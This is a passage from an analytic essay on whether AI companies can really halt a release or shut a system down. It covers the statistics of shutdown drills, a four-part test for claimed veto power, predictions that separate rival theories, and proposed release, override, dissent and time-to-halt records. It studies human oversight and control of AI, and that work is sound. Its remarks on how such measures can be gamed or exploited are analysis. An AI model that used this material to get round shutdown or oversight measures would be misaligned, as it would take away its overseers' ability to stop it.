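Successful drills are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a shutdown fails with probability f, it works twenty times in a row with probability (1 − f)²⁰, which is about 5 per cent when f is 14 per cent. Twenty successful drills are therefore reasonable grounds for thinking that the failure rate is below 14 per cent, but not that it is much lower. To be equally sure that the rate is below 1 per cent, the company would need about 300 successful drills in a row. It could run that many on an AI agent that restarts in a minute, but could hardly do so on a hospital system.

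Announced drills mostly measure how long it takes to carry out an order, which is often the shortest part of a stop. A better drill would begin with an unexplained warning on an ordinary night shift, and observers would record when staff noticed it, when they decided to stop the system and when it stopped.

Written rules come last because organisations often adopt them to look respectable and then carry on as before. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this idea, called decoupling, from institutional theory. A committee may exist but have no influence, or everybody may bypass a binding policy. A rule is better evidence once it has made someone do something they didn't want to do.

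### Four things to ask a company for

Rosenbacke and colleagues call an authority that nobody has ever used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Under their test, anyone who claims to be able to say no must provide the name of the person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the organisation has used or has tested under independent observation. If the organisation has done neither, it must say so.

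Naming the person responsible for a decision makes it harder to hide who made it behind a committee, but a company can name someone who has no influence and whom it may simply plan to blame. The date of the decision helps show whether a procedure could have led to it. If a company announces a review procedure in June and describes a stop in April as its first success, the April stop can't be evidence that the procedure works.

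Rosenbacke and colleagues would give most weight to the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to order a stop. This is a good choice because it captures some of the influence that a count of stops misses, though it still leaves out plans that developers dropped before anyone challenged them. It would also be easy to inflate, since a team that wants to look responsive can add a risky feature and then remove it when a reviewer objects. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to game any such number as soon as it matters, and want an outside supervisor to keep the raw logs.

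A stop that has been used or tested is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence, but the test also accepts an honest statement that neither has happened, which weakens it as a measure of power. A company could answer that its head of safety has had a veto since March, that she has stopped nothing, and that nobody has tested the procedure. That answer would include a name, a date, a number and an honest statement, but an outsider would still know almost nothing about whether she could stop a release. The test does show whether a company will commit itself to something that others can check. Measuring power would also require finding out who opposed the stop, what the company gave up and what happened next.

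Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they could benefit if companies adopted it. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but the weakness in the fourth requirement doesn't depend on who wrote it.

### What each answer predicts

Some people think the power to stop deployment is real, some think competition has taken it away, and others think it exists only after release. All three groups can explain most of what happened in 2026, but they would disagree more about events like the following.

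| Event | If people can really stop a release | If competition decides | If people have power only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival launches a similar model during a pause | The pause lasts until the safety work is done | The pause soon ends | The pause soon ends, and courts deal with any harm |
| A lenient reviewer replaces a strict one | Riskier releases follow | Little changes | Little changes |
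| Safety staff want another month and executives don't | The staff sometimes get it | The launch goes ahead | The launch goes ahead |
| A new law makes developers pay more for harm | Some effect, but companies also stop models without such a law | Companies pay and carry on | Companies add safeguards and avoid the most costly uses |

The length of pauses can also help distinguish the first two answers. If competition limits how long the leading company can pause, its pauses should get shorter as its lead shrinks, say from six months to two. If the company is free to stop, its pauses should last as long as the safety work takes, and some should last longer than its lead. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks was too short to show which answer is right.

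The third answer is harder to separate from the first, because fear of being sued can also stop a release. The two would lead to different decisions when harm is hard to trace. Suppose a company's safety staff are equally worried about two models. One might give bad financial advice to named customers, who could easily sue. The other might help an anonymous hacker, whose victims would probably never find out which model he had used. The company will be much more careful with the first model if only liability matters, but it should hold back both if the safety staff have power of their own.

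The government's Fable 5 order could reflect a policy of stopping dangerous models or of punishing companies it dislikes. If the government issued an order just as quickly against a developer on good terms with officials after a similar bypass, that would support the first explanation.

None of these predictions covers Lukes's worry that people may have lost the wish to say no. A company could check for this by sending outside experts the files from past releases, with the company's name and the final decision removed. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a precedent from China a thousand years ago, where examiners marked sealed papers that clerks had copied out to hide who wrote them. If most outsiders would have refused a release that every insider approved, the insiders may have come to share the company's assumptions. But the outsiders might be too cautious or understand the model less well,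 so someone would still have to examine the reasons on both sides.

### Records that nobody outside can read

Companies probably have much of the evidence that would settle these questions. Leading developers publish safety frameworks and reports on their models' risks, but they don't routinely publish records showing how they decided whether to release a model. In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that, as far as they could see, no laboratory had yet described who outside the company could stop anything.

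A release log would list every proposed release with its dates, including those that developers changed or withdrew. Researchers could then count how many bad plans there were to begin with, which they can't do from the thirty quiet releases alone. Early drafts would be especially valuable, because a plan that became safer the week before it reached the reviewer is about the most direct evidence anyone could get that the developer changed it in expectation of an objection.

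Override counts would measure how often executives overrule the safety staff and how often people overrule software. Neither count means much alone, for the same reason that the approval rate for Claude Code doesn't. Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues at RAND are developing what they call agency audits, which would examine how each new AI model might affect people's ability to make decisions. An audit that also planted some wrong recommendations could show whether people rarely overrule software because it has improved or because they aren't paying attention.

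A dissent file would record who objected, when, and what happened to the objection. The time matters most, because a company that records objections after the decision can show only that it heard them. Publishing the objectors' names could deter junior staff from speaking up, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would give those names to an independent supervisor and publish a summary, along with the name of anyone who overrode a warning.

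A time-to-halt record would give the hours from the first sign of trouble to the order to stop, and from that order until the last copy stopped running. Companies could publish this for drills without revealing anything about how their models work, so it is perhaps the easiest of the four to ask for. They may reasonably fear that publishing it for real incidents would help an attacker.

Publication would change the records too. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare executives who have too much to lose with a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. An executive who must publish every override might make sure nobody puts an objection in writing, and an inspector who reads only the file would then miss those objections.

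She would have to start somewhere else, for instance by asking employees in private whether they had ever objected to a release, and then checking the file for each objection. If one in ten objections had gone missing at random, a check of twenty would find at least one missing 88 per cent of the time.
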